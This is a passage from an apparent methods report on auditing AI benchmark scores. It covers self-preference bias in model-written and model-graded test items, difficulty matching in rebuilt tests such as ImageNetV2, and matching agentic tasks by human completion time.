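| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writing and grading | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Grading added little for GPT-4.1 but most of the bias for Claude. When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first on average.

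The writing bias nearly vanished when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues think this is because models write varied English but repeat a few patterns in languages they know poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts in those languages were full of repeated phrases, and each model translated its own garbled text better than other models did. They also describe the bias as near zero for English and Korean prompts in an open-ended chat task that combined writing and grading, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in both English and Korean, almost the same as in Bemba.

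Language models can favor their own answers when grading, even with objective criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) checked judges' decisions against programs that could verify each criterion. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it. Using a panel of judges reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. If the same judge grades both forms of an audit, much of its bias cancels out in the difference between their scores.

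### Evidence against an own-family advantage

In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) found no significant advantage. Their 240 items ask whether a software version satisfies a requirement. For example, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1" in Rust's package manager, because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote 60 items, and 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the answers the models wrote for their items and kept only items on which two independent programs gave the same answer.

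| Model | Own family's items (%) | Other families' items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 83.9 |

Only Gemini's difference is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what familiarity bias would produce. But this comparison doesn't account for differences in difficulty between the writers' items. If Gemini simply wrote the hardest items, it would do worse on its own, while Claude and GPT models would do better on theirs because Gemini's items would lower their scores in the last column. The table shows this pattern. *BenchBench* (2026), which found small own-family advantages for most families and disadvantages for Claude and Qwen3, warns about the same problem.

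Averaging over the families cancels out differences in item difficulty, because every writer's items then count equally as "own" and "other". The average difference is +2.9 points for the Claude models, +7.7 for the GPT models and −13.9 for Gemini, for an overall average of −1.1. Chen and Liu's data therefore show no own-family advantage on average, and Gemini's result probably reflects how hard its items are more than who wrote them. With 60 items per writer, though, chance could move the overall average by roughly 5 points either way, so a small advantage is still possible.

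Other recent benchmarks give similar averages. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks with software tools, models scored on average 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family, but individual differences ranged from −19.0 to +28.2 points. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports almost no bias for four model families that wrote items, and none of them ranked first on its own test.

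The answer key probably explains most of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues used the writer's key, which accounted for most of the bias they found, while Chen and Liu discarded it. Chen and Liu's items were also short and formulaic, which left little room for style, unlike Xu and colleagues' texts in Bemba. Chen and Liu also asked the writers for difficult items, and a model trying to write hard items may pick ones it finds hard itself.

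Model size may matter too. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller models did better on data they had generated and larger models didn't. That would help explain the bias of GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the writing bias that Xu and colleagues found in frontier models. For an English-language audit with verified keys, a bias of a few points at most seems more likely than a large one, though a few points can still matter when the gap is only 8.

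### How the bias distorts an audit

In this made-up example, models A, B and C come from unrelated developers. Each writes 200 items with verified answer keys, and all three answer all 600 items. The table shows the percentage of items each model answers correctly.

| Examinee | A's items | B's items | C's items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| B | 66 | 77 | 73 | 72 |
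| C | 58 | 63 | 71 | 64 |
| Average | 68 | 73 | 75 | 72 |

Model A seems to have no advantage, because it scores 80 on its own items and averages 80 on the others. But its items are the hardest. To predict its score on them without any familiarity bias, add its row average to the column average and subtract the overall average: 80 + 68 − 72 = 76. Its actual score is 4 points higher. B and C also score 4 points above the prediction on their own items, and every other score is 2 points below it. The own-item advantage is the difference between +4 and −2, or 6 points. (The 4 points alone understate it, because a model's advantage on its own items also raises the averages used in the prediction.)

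The calculation assumes that, apart from this advantage, a stronger model leads by the same number of points on every writer's items. With more models, a regression that includes writer, examinee and their interaction can estimate the advantage. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used such a regression to confirm bias in tests that language models had written for search systems.

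Suppose the auditor suspects that A's score on an official, human-written test is inflated. A, B and C would score 78, 70 and 62 on it without inflation. A actually scores 86, so its score is inflated by 8 points. The auditor corrects A's gap using either B or C as the reference examinee.

| Writer of the audit form | Reference examinee | A's gap | Estimated form difference | Estimated inflation |
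|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | C | 7 | −1 | 8 |
| B | B | 7 | −7 | 14 |

If A, the audited system, writes the audit form, its familiarity with the items hides 6 of the 8 points of inflation in its score. If B writes the form and also serves as the reference, B's advantage makes the form seem easier than it is, and the estimate of A's inflation rises to 14 points. The auditor estimates the inflation correctly only when the writer is unrelated to both the audited system and the reference.

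### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to exclude the audited system's model family from writing items, since models in the same family can share its tendencies. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which four models chose between retrieved passages and passages that models had written. The models favored passages by others in their family almost as strongly as their own, though the data covered only two families. Excluding the family also keeps the new items off its developer's servers. If another company's model writes the items, the auditor still has to stop that company from passing them on, or instead run an open model on the auditor's own machines.

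Leaderboard organizers can exclude items written by a model's own family when scoring that model. In *DynamicMCPBench*, glm-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks, and excluding them lowered its overall score from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the third-placed model. Because exclusions change which items count, the comparison is fairest if every model is rescored on the same remaining items.

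Using several unrelated writers reduces the bias. In the example, if A, B and C each write a third of the form and the reference examinee is unrelated to all three, A's advantage falls from 6 points to 2. Yuan and colleagues found that a simple mixture of three writers had a self-bias of 0.031 and a mixture of seven had 0.008, compared with about 0.10 for single writers in mathematics. Their full method, which also corrects individual items and gives more weight to writers that agree with the consensus, averaged 0.009 and used about 30% more tokens.

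Correcting items without mixing writers reduced the bias much less. Showing a writer other models' answers and letting it revise its key lowered the bias from 0.121 to 0.111 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.058 in language understanding. This may be because the writer still decided the final key, and the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A program that calculates the answers, or an expert who solves each item without seeing the key, should do better.

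More varied source text helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts and compared them with 50 random ones. The writing bias shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's changed from −0.05 to +0.05. Selecting texts this way requires generating about four times as many as the auditor needs.

People can rewrite items to remove a model's style, but none of these studies measured the effect of doing so. Style accounted for only 0.006 to 0.021 in Yuan and colleagues' results, so rewriting would probably help less than a verified answer key. Having models reword one another's items reduced the bias in mathematics from 0.121 to 0.107 and made no difference in commonsense reasoning. A model that rewords items may also add its own style.

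### Good items of the wrong difficulty

Even without familiarity bias, generated items can be too easy or too hard. Models from two companies may write items of different difficulty from the same material. In *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote items from the same 100 source texts. GPT-6-sol scored 89.0% on Qwen-Plus's items and 84.3% on Claude Opus 5.5's. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.0 to 10.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

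*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with a professional exam. For each of 1,071 SAT mathematics questions, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a new question with the same topic, skill and intended difficulty. The same two models then rated all the questions on 24 criteria. An equivalence test checked whether the three sets' ratings differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

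The generated questions were equivalent to the SAT questions on only 9 to 12 criteria, depending on the judge and the method of comparison. These included factual accuracy, correct keys and clear answer options, but not difficulty, depth of skill or the plausibility of wrong options. Both judges rated the generated questions slightly higher for depth, so failing a criterion didn't always mean that they were worse.

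These ratings are weak evidence about difficulty, because the judges had written the new questions and nobody answered them. Language models are also poor at estimating how hard a question is. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' estimates with measured difficulty on a large reading and writing test. The best model's agreement was 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models were poor at recognizing hard items, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

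*From Model to Classroom* (2025) tested human-written and generated multiple-choice questions in Portuguese with students and found no significant difference in difficulty, though the human-written ones were slightly harder. Asking a model for questions of a particular difficulty is less reliable. When Islam and colleagues requested easy and medium questions, nearly all of them were too easy to show differences between models, so they kept only those they had requested as hard. An auditor should generate more items than the form needs and measure their difficulty by giving them to examinees.

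## Selecting items to match difficulty

Once an auditor has a pool of checked items from experts, templates or language models, they must choose which ones to include in the parallel form. The usual method is to sort both the official items and the candidates into levels of difficulty, then draw candidates from each level in the same proportions as in the official test.

Suppose the official form has 200 items, the pool has 1,000 candidates, and the auditor knows how often reference systems pass each one.

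| Pass rate | Official items | Candidates | Candidates to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 104 | 5 |
| 20–40% | 30 | 248 | 30 |
| 40–60% | 60 | 296 | 60 |
| 60–80% | 69 | 248 | 69 |
| 80–100% | 36 | 104 | 36 |

The official items have an average pass rate of 60% and the candidates 50%, so a form made of 200 random candidates would be about 10 percentage points too hard. Drawing candidates so that each difficulty level has the same share of items as in the official form fixes this. Matching only the average would not be enough. A form with 100 items that every system passes and 100 with a 20% pass rate also averages 60%, but a better system can gain points on only half of the items.

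This method relies on exact pass rates, but the ones in the table are estimates, and their errors shift the new form's difficulty in one direction.

### Measures of difficulty

Human agreement, the share of people who give an item its official answer, is a suitable measure of difficulty for tasks such as labeling pictures or judging whether a request is harmful. But the items that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for AI systems. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 image test with new pictures, every model they tested did worse, but nine graduate students who labeled roughly the hardest 5% of each set did about equally well on both.

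Counting solution steps, as in GSM1k, adds almost no noise, but matching on the count doesn't correct for any difference in difficulty between problems with the same number of steps.

Pass rates of reference systems measure difficulty more directly. As with equating, the reference systems' scores on the official items must not be inflated, so the audited system's own pass rates cannot be used.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match the "Misconceptions" category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. To check that the two sets were equally difficult, they gave both to three models too old to have seen TruthfulQA. Each model's scores on the two sets differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, and none of the differences was significant. For two of the models, though, the margin of error was 7 or 8 points, which is wide compared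 with the inflation of up to 16 points that the researchers then reported for newer models. The old models were also weak, so the researchers had to boost their scores with worked examples and extra guesses.

Haimes and colleagues left out one part of TruthfulQA because they could not match it. For that part, TruthfulQA discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. A model used to filter the official items would also be a poor reference examinee. Filtering keeps the items it failed, including some it failed by bad luck, so the official form looks harder for that model than for others of equal ability.

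### Rebuilding CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 set aside as the official test. Its makers had students pick suitable pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected more pictures from Tiny Images.

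The researchers who built CIFAR-10.1, a new set of pictures matched to CIFAR-10, first traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword, because the mix of keywords within a class can be odd. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". They used the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover over 95% of CIFAR-10. One researcher did the job that students had done for CIFAR-10, looking through the existing pictures for each keyword and picking about 9,000 new ones. A second researcher removed unclear pictures. They then drew about 2,000 at random in the original keyword proportions and replaced any near-copies of pictures already in CIFAR-10. They ran no models until they had finished the new set, so that existing models could not influence which pictures they chose.

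This procedure matched the content closely but relied on the researchers' judgment to match the difficulty. Deep-learning models lost 4 to 10 points in the 2018 paper. The 2019 paper, which added newer models, reports drops of 3 to 15 points across all models.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

For ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, Recht and colleagues matched difficulty explicitly. They downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from Flickr, which had supplied nearly all of the official validation set, searching first for pictures from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. Crowdworkers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers mixed in official pictures so that the same workers judged both sets.

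For each class, they sorted the official pictures into five levels of selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the official goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew four of the ten new goldfish pictures from that level. They also reviewed every picture by hand and replaced the faulty ones.

The resulting 10,000 pictures, called ImageNetV2, had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the official pictures. By this measure the new test should have been slightly easier, but models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it.

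| Test | Model | Old score (%) | New score (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

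The rankings hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

On the CIFAR-10 line, a model that scores 85% on the old test gets about 71% on the new one, and a model that scores 97% gets about 91%, so a 12-point lead grows to about 20 points.

### Harder pictures or overfitting?

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new pictures were harder. *Overfitting* to the official tests, a form of inflation, had seemed a likely cause because researchers had tuned models against both tests for almost ten years. But overfitting should have made the drops larger for later models, and the later, stronger models tended to lose fewer points.

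To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, the researchers built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool, using pictures that more workers had selected.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the official pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

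The choice of pictures alone changed the average score by about 14 points. Other explanations accounted for little of the drops. Retuning one model's settings raised its score on the new CIFAR-10 pictures by only half a point. Near-copies of training pictures in the official test could explain about 0.6 points of a typical 8-point drop.

However, the slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test can produce such a slope by itself. The form difference shrinks near the top of the scale, as in the earlier Rasch example. To allow for this, Recht and colleagues also plotted scores on a *probit scale*, which converts each percentage to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On that scale, the three CIFAR-10 models in the table drop by 0.45, 0.44 and 0.45 units. The new test is harder by about the same amount for all three, with no sign that the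 best model was overfitted more than the others.

The ImageNet models drop by 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31 units, with the largest drop for the best model. Its drop is 0.05 units larger than the smallest, which corresponds to about 1.5 points at that model's level. This difference could come from slight overfitting, chance, or a wider spread of difficulty in the new set.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's new score by about the same amount. They also could not fully explain why the ImageNetV2 pictures were harder even though the selection frequencies seemed to match.

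### Why the matching failed

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in the selection frequencies. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the ones that always land heads, but on the next flip only about half of them will land heads.

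A selection rate based on ten workers is also a noisy measurement. Suppose eight of ten workers select each of two pictures, one from Flickr and one from the official ImageNet set. Most Flickr candidates are fairly poor, so the Flickr picture's true selection rate is more likely to be 7 in 10 than 9 in 10. The reverse is more likely for the official picture, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered their set for quality. Matching the two by their observed rates therefore probably pairs an overrated picture with an underrated one.

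Checking the averages afterwards doesn't reveal the problem if the check reuses the judgments that guided the selection. Engstrom and colleagues showed this by repeating the matching on the original data, using five workers' judgments per candidate and holding back the rest. The new set's average was 0.71 on the judgments used for matching, the same as ImageNet's, but 0.69 on those held back.

The researchers then collected new judgments from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the official pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the new workers were more reliable. ImageNetV2 was actually about 4.5 points less clear than the original set, although it had earlier looked 2 points clearer.

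Finally, they estimated how models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. The original drop was 11.7 ± 1.0 points. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40-worker readings reduced it to 5.7. Those readings are still noisy, so they tried two corrections. The jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies behind the readings reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. With that model, the slope between old and new scores fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

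The remaining 3.6 points may have causes other than overfitting. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise that the model doesn't account for. The official pictures had also passed two rounds of human judgment, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. Reporting the whole 11.7-point drop as inflation would have overstated the inflation at least threefold.

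### A formula for the bias

Engstrom and colleagues also calculated the bias for a simple case. The candidates' true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and those of the official items follow Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher average. If each item gets n readings, the selected set is a mixture:

selected set = n / (n + α + β) × official distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × pool distribution

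With α = β = 2, the pool averages 0.500 and the official items average 0.600, as in the table of 200 items and 1,000 candidates. With n = 10, the selected set is a mixture of 71% (10/14) official distribution and 29% unfiltered pool, so its average is 0.71 × 0.600 + 0.29 × 0.500 = 0.571. With n = 40, the shares are 91% and 9%, and the average is 0.591.

The mixture arises from how often matching accepts a candidate. With perfect readings, the chance of acceptance would be proportional to the candidate's true frequency, s. With ten readings and α = 2, it is proportional to 10s + 2. The first term rises in proportion to s, as it would with perfect readings, but the second adds the same amount regardless of the candidate's quality. For the average candidate, s is 0.5, so the two terms are 5 and 2, and their shares are 5/7 (71%) and 2/7 (29%).

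### AI items and a few test runs

The same bias appears when an auditor selects items for an AI test based on their pass rates over a few runs. The table uses the same two distributions, with true pass rates in place of selection frequencies.

| Runs per item | Share from official distribution | Average pass rate of selected items | Difference from official form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 52.0% | 8.0 points |
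| 3 | 43% | 54.3% | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 56% | 55.6% | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 71% | 57.1% | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 91% | 59.1% | 0.9 points |

With three runs per item, the audit form would be 5.7 points too hard for the reference systems. If it were also about that much too hard for the audited system, the bias would explain most of an 8-point score gap. The bias always moves the form's difficulty towards that of the candidate pool. If the candidates are easier than the official items, as model-written ones often are, the form will be too easy and will hide score inflation.

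Repeated runs of one system don't fully solve the problem, because an item can suit that system unusually well. If two runs of the same system on an item correlate at 0.5 after allowing for the item's general difficulty, 40 runs are equivalent to only about two independent readings, by the earlier formula for effective sample size. A few runs from each of many unrelated systems give a much better estimate of the item's difficulty.

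A recent example comes from tests of coding agents, which commonly use three runs per task. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), Zhang and Long reanalyzed 7,554 runs from SkillsBench, which measures whether agents do better with a folder of written instructions, called a skill. They tested a rule that gives an agent the skill only if its score without the skill is low. When they replayed the recorded runs, the rule seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 points. But it still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points when they shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels so that skills could have no effect. The same runs were used both to make the decision and to measure the result, so luck in those runs looked like improvement. Zhang and Long found no significant improvement on runs that weren't used to make the decision.

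### Remedies

After choosing the items, the auditor should set aside the results used to choose them and run the reference systems again on both forms. With 200 items on each form and ten new runs per item, the standard error of the difference in average pass rate is about 1.4 points in this example. The auditor can adjust scores for any difference between the forms. Swapping items until the new results match would bring the bias back, so every round of swaps needs another set of runs.

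The same precaution helps with other item properties. To find items that favor particular model families, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) estimates the effects separately in two halves of the data. It examines what such items have in common using only those among the most extreme 20% in both halves.

*Shrinkage* corrects the readings before selection by pulling each one towards the average of the group it came from. If an item passes k of n runs and its group follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the corrected estimate is

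(k + α) / (n + α + β)

A candidate item passed in two of three runs gets a corrected estimate of (2 + 2) / (3 + 4) = 57%. An official item with the same record gets (2 + 3) / (3 + 5) = 63%, because its group has α = 3 rather than 2, so the two items don't match. The auditor can estimate α and β from the pass counts of the whole group. If difficulty differs by topic or writer, each topic or writer needs its own average. Matching the corrected estimates gives the form the correct average difficulty if the distributions are right, but it doesn't guarantee the correct spread of difficulty.

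More readings per item also reduce the bias. In the original ImageNet data, the drop was about 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues matched with five workers per picture and 12 points with ten. Filtering the pool before matching helps too. In another experiment, they kept only candidates that at least two of four workers had selected, then matched using five other workers' judgments. Models scored about 3 points higher on the resulting set than on one from the unfiltered pool, although the two sets had almost the same selection frequency on the readings used for matching. An auditor can likewise use a few cheap runs to remove unsuitable AI items and new runs to match the rest.

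Randomly splitting one original pool, the Army's method, avoids the bias because neither form is selected to resemble the other. If test makers split 400 items like the official ones above into two forms of 200, the chance difference in average pass rate has a standard error of about 2 points. They can reduce this by pairing items with similar measured pass rates and randomly assigning one item from each pair to each form. Noise in the measured pass rates makes the pairs less similar but doesn't favor either form. An auditor who arrives too late to split the official pool can still split the new items this way, using one half now and keeping the other secret for the next audit.

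## Matching long agentic tasks by human completion time

Matching items by pass rate works best with hundreds of candidates and many cheap runs, and tests of AI agents usually have neither. An *agentic task* takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, an agent might have to find receipts in an inbox, a bank account and an old report, then file an expense claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of only 108 such tasks, in which agents operate a desktop computer. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at its best-scoring setting, so running one candidate task 40 times would cost almost $2,900.

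Pass rates on these tasks are also coarse. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, runs an agent six times on each of its software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If an agent passes two tasks on all six runs, its pass rates can't show which is harder. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that pass/fail results become less informative as tasks get longer.

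An auditor can instead match tasks by *human completion time*, the time a skilled person takes to finish a task. Measuring it requires no AI runs, so contaminated systems can't distort it.

### How METR measures a task's length

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

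Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task usually gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up after two hours, the task's length is 60 minutes, the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90.

For 29% of the tasks, or about 66, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead. The share is probably higher among longer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) counts only 96 tasks with timed lengths, which would fit if it left out the 66 tasks that take 30 seconds or less. If so, about 40% of the remaining tasks have estimated lengths.

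Counting only successes usually makes tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or give up. If the fourth engineer would have finished in three hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 79 minutes. Failures are common on long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

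This bias affects an audit when people succeed more often on one form than the other. Suppose an official task and its mirror both have a recorded length of 60 minutes, but 50% of people succeed on the official task and 90% on the mirror. Suppose also that the natural logarithms of people's times have a standard deviation of 0.7, and that the slowest people are always the ones who fail. If everyone had finished, the official task's length would have been about 105 minutes and the mirror's about 69. This is an extreme case, since some people fail because they rush, which biases the recorded length in the opposite direction.

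Who is timed can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare published times for the official tasks with a different group's times for the new ones.

### How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

Across METR's tasks as a whole, human completion time is a good predictor of difficulty for AI. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from AI results alone, then compared it with the logarithm of human time. A straight-line fit using one accounted for 81% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

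An R² of 0.81 still allows large prediction errors here, because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. If the natural logarithms of their lengths have a standard deviation of about 3, which is plausible for that range, a typical task's difficulty differs from what its length predicts by about 1.4 units, which is as large as the effect of tripling the length.

Liu and colleagues also used BRIDGE to predict human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, their predictions had an R² of only 0.45 with the times in which people first solved each challenge, although 92% were within a factor of two. They see the method as a way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. Using it on the official form in an audit would be risky. If systems have memorized a three-hour task, BRIDGE will underestimate how long it takes people, and the auditor will match it with a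 new task that is too easy and miss the inflation the audit was meant to detect.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human completion time to difficulty for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is, on average, only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

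Nguyen and Fithian judge how informative human time is by a *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the variation in difficulty that time explains divided by the variation it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that time explains half of the variation, which corresponds to a line with a slope of 0.71 when both variables are in standard deviations (0.71² is about 0.5). They consider the ratio good for the suite as a whole (BRIDGE's R² of 0.81 would make it about 4). But the curve is much flatter than that line between 2 and 30 minutes, so matching two tasks on time in this range does little to match their difficulty.

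Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate. Random timing errors would flatten the curve, so they may explain part of the flat stretch. Their model also allows difficulty to vary between *task families* (groups of similar tasks) and between tasks within a family. If an auditor writes each mirror within the same family as its official task, the family's effect on difficulty cancels out.

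METR's own suite provides a real example of a form difference. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170-task suite with the current one, which keeps most of the old tasks. It then re-estimated each model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method that March, so the current figures differ somewhat.)

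A time horizon accounts for task length, so these changes suggest that the new suite is easier at some lengths and harder at others. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimates are noisy, and the old and new intervals overlap for both models. But if the shifts are real, no constant correction would fit both models.

### Computer use and other domains

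Human completion time seems to predict difficulty less well for computer-use tasks. Two annotators timed each task in OSWorld 2.0, and its developers compared these times with the average partial scores of five AI models. They counted a task as hard for agents if its average score was below 0.3 and as easy if it was above 0.7.

| Time for a skilled person | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
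|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks are more often hard for agents, but many short ones are hard too, and only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes are easy. Some steps take people almost no time but are difficult for agents. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up window that moves around the screen, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

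The result for short tasks is probably based on very few tasks. The percentages fit a split of 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long tasks. If that split is right, 44.4% is 4 out of 9 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 73%. Length had a clearer effect on full completion than on partial scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any task over 163 minutes.

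*InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families, and success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest. Comparing tasks within a family is closer to the comparison an auditor makes. The researchers measured length by counting the actions in a reference solution, which an auditor can do without timing anyone. They warn that length may not be the cause, because longer tasks can also require more searching or have stricter safety rules.

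Human time may be of little use in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding. Before relying on human time, an auditor should check that it predicts difficulty for the type of task on the official form.

### What an error in length does to scores

Suppose four people complete a task, their times have a geometric mean of 60 minutes, and the standard deviation of log times is again 0.7. The standard error of the average log time is 0.7 / √4 = 0.35, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.69 in each direction. A difference of 0.69 in log time is a factor of 2 in minutes, so the interval for the task's true length runs from 30 to 120 minutes.

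On BRIDGE's scale, doubling a task's length adds ln 2 / ln 2.26 = 0.85 units of difficulty. The effect on the success rate also depends on the task's *discrimination*, which is how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. The table shows the expected success rate of a system that would solve a 60-minute task half the time.

| True length | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 2 | Constant risk of failure |
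|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 70% | 85% | 71% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| 240 minutes | 15% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues found higher discrimination for METR's tasks and SWE-bench than for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The same error in task length can therefore matter much more on some tests than on others.

The last column assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human time, so doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) says that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed this rule for METR's data and later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The paper objects that comparing tasks of different lengths can't distinguish a risk that falls during each task from differences between tasks, although repeated runs can help.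 For a single doubling, the constant-risk rule gives nearly the same answer as a discrimination of 1.

If four people time each task in a pair, both measurements have errors, so two tasks with the same measured length could differ by a factor of 2.6 in true length. Most of this error averages out over a whole form. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the average difference in length is about 15% either way. A difference of that size changes a mid-range system's expected score by at most about 4 points.

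A larger problem is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. If a typical task is 1.4 units away from the difficulty its length predicts, two forms of 50 tasks with identical lengths could still differ by roughly 10 points in expected score. Timing more people would reduce this only a little, so the money is better spent on matching other features and on pilot runs.

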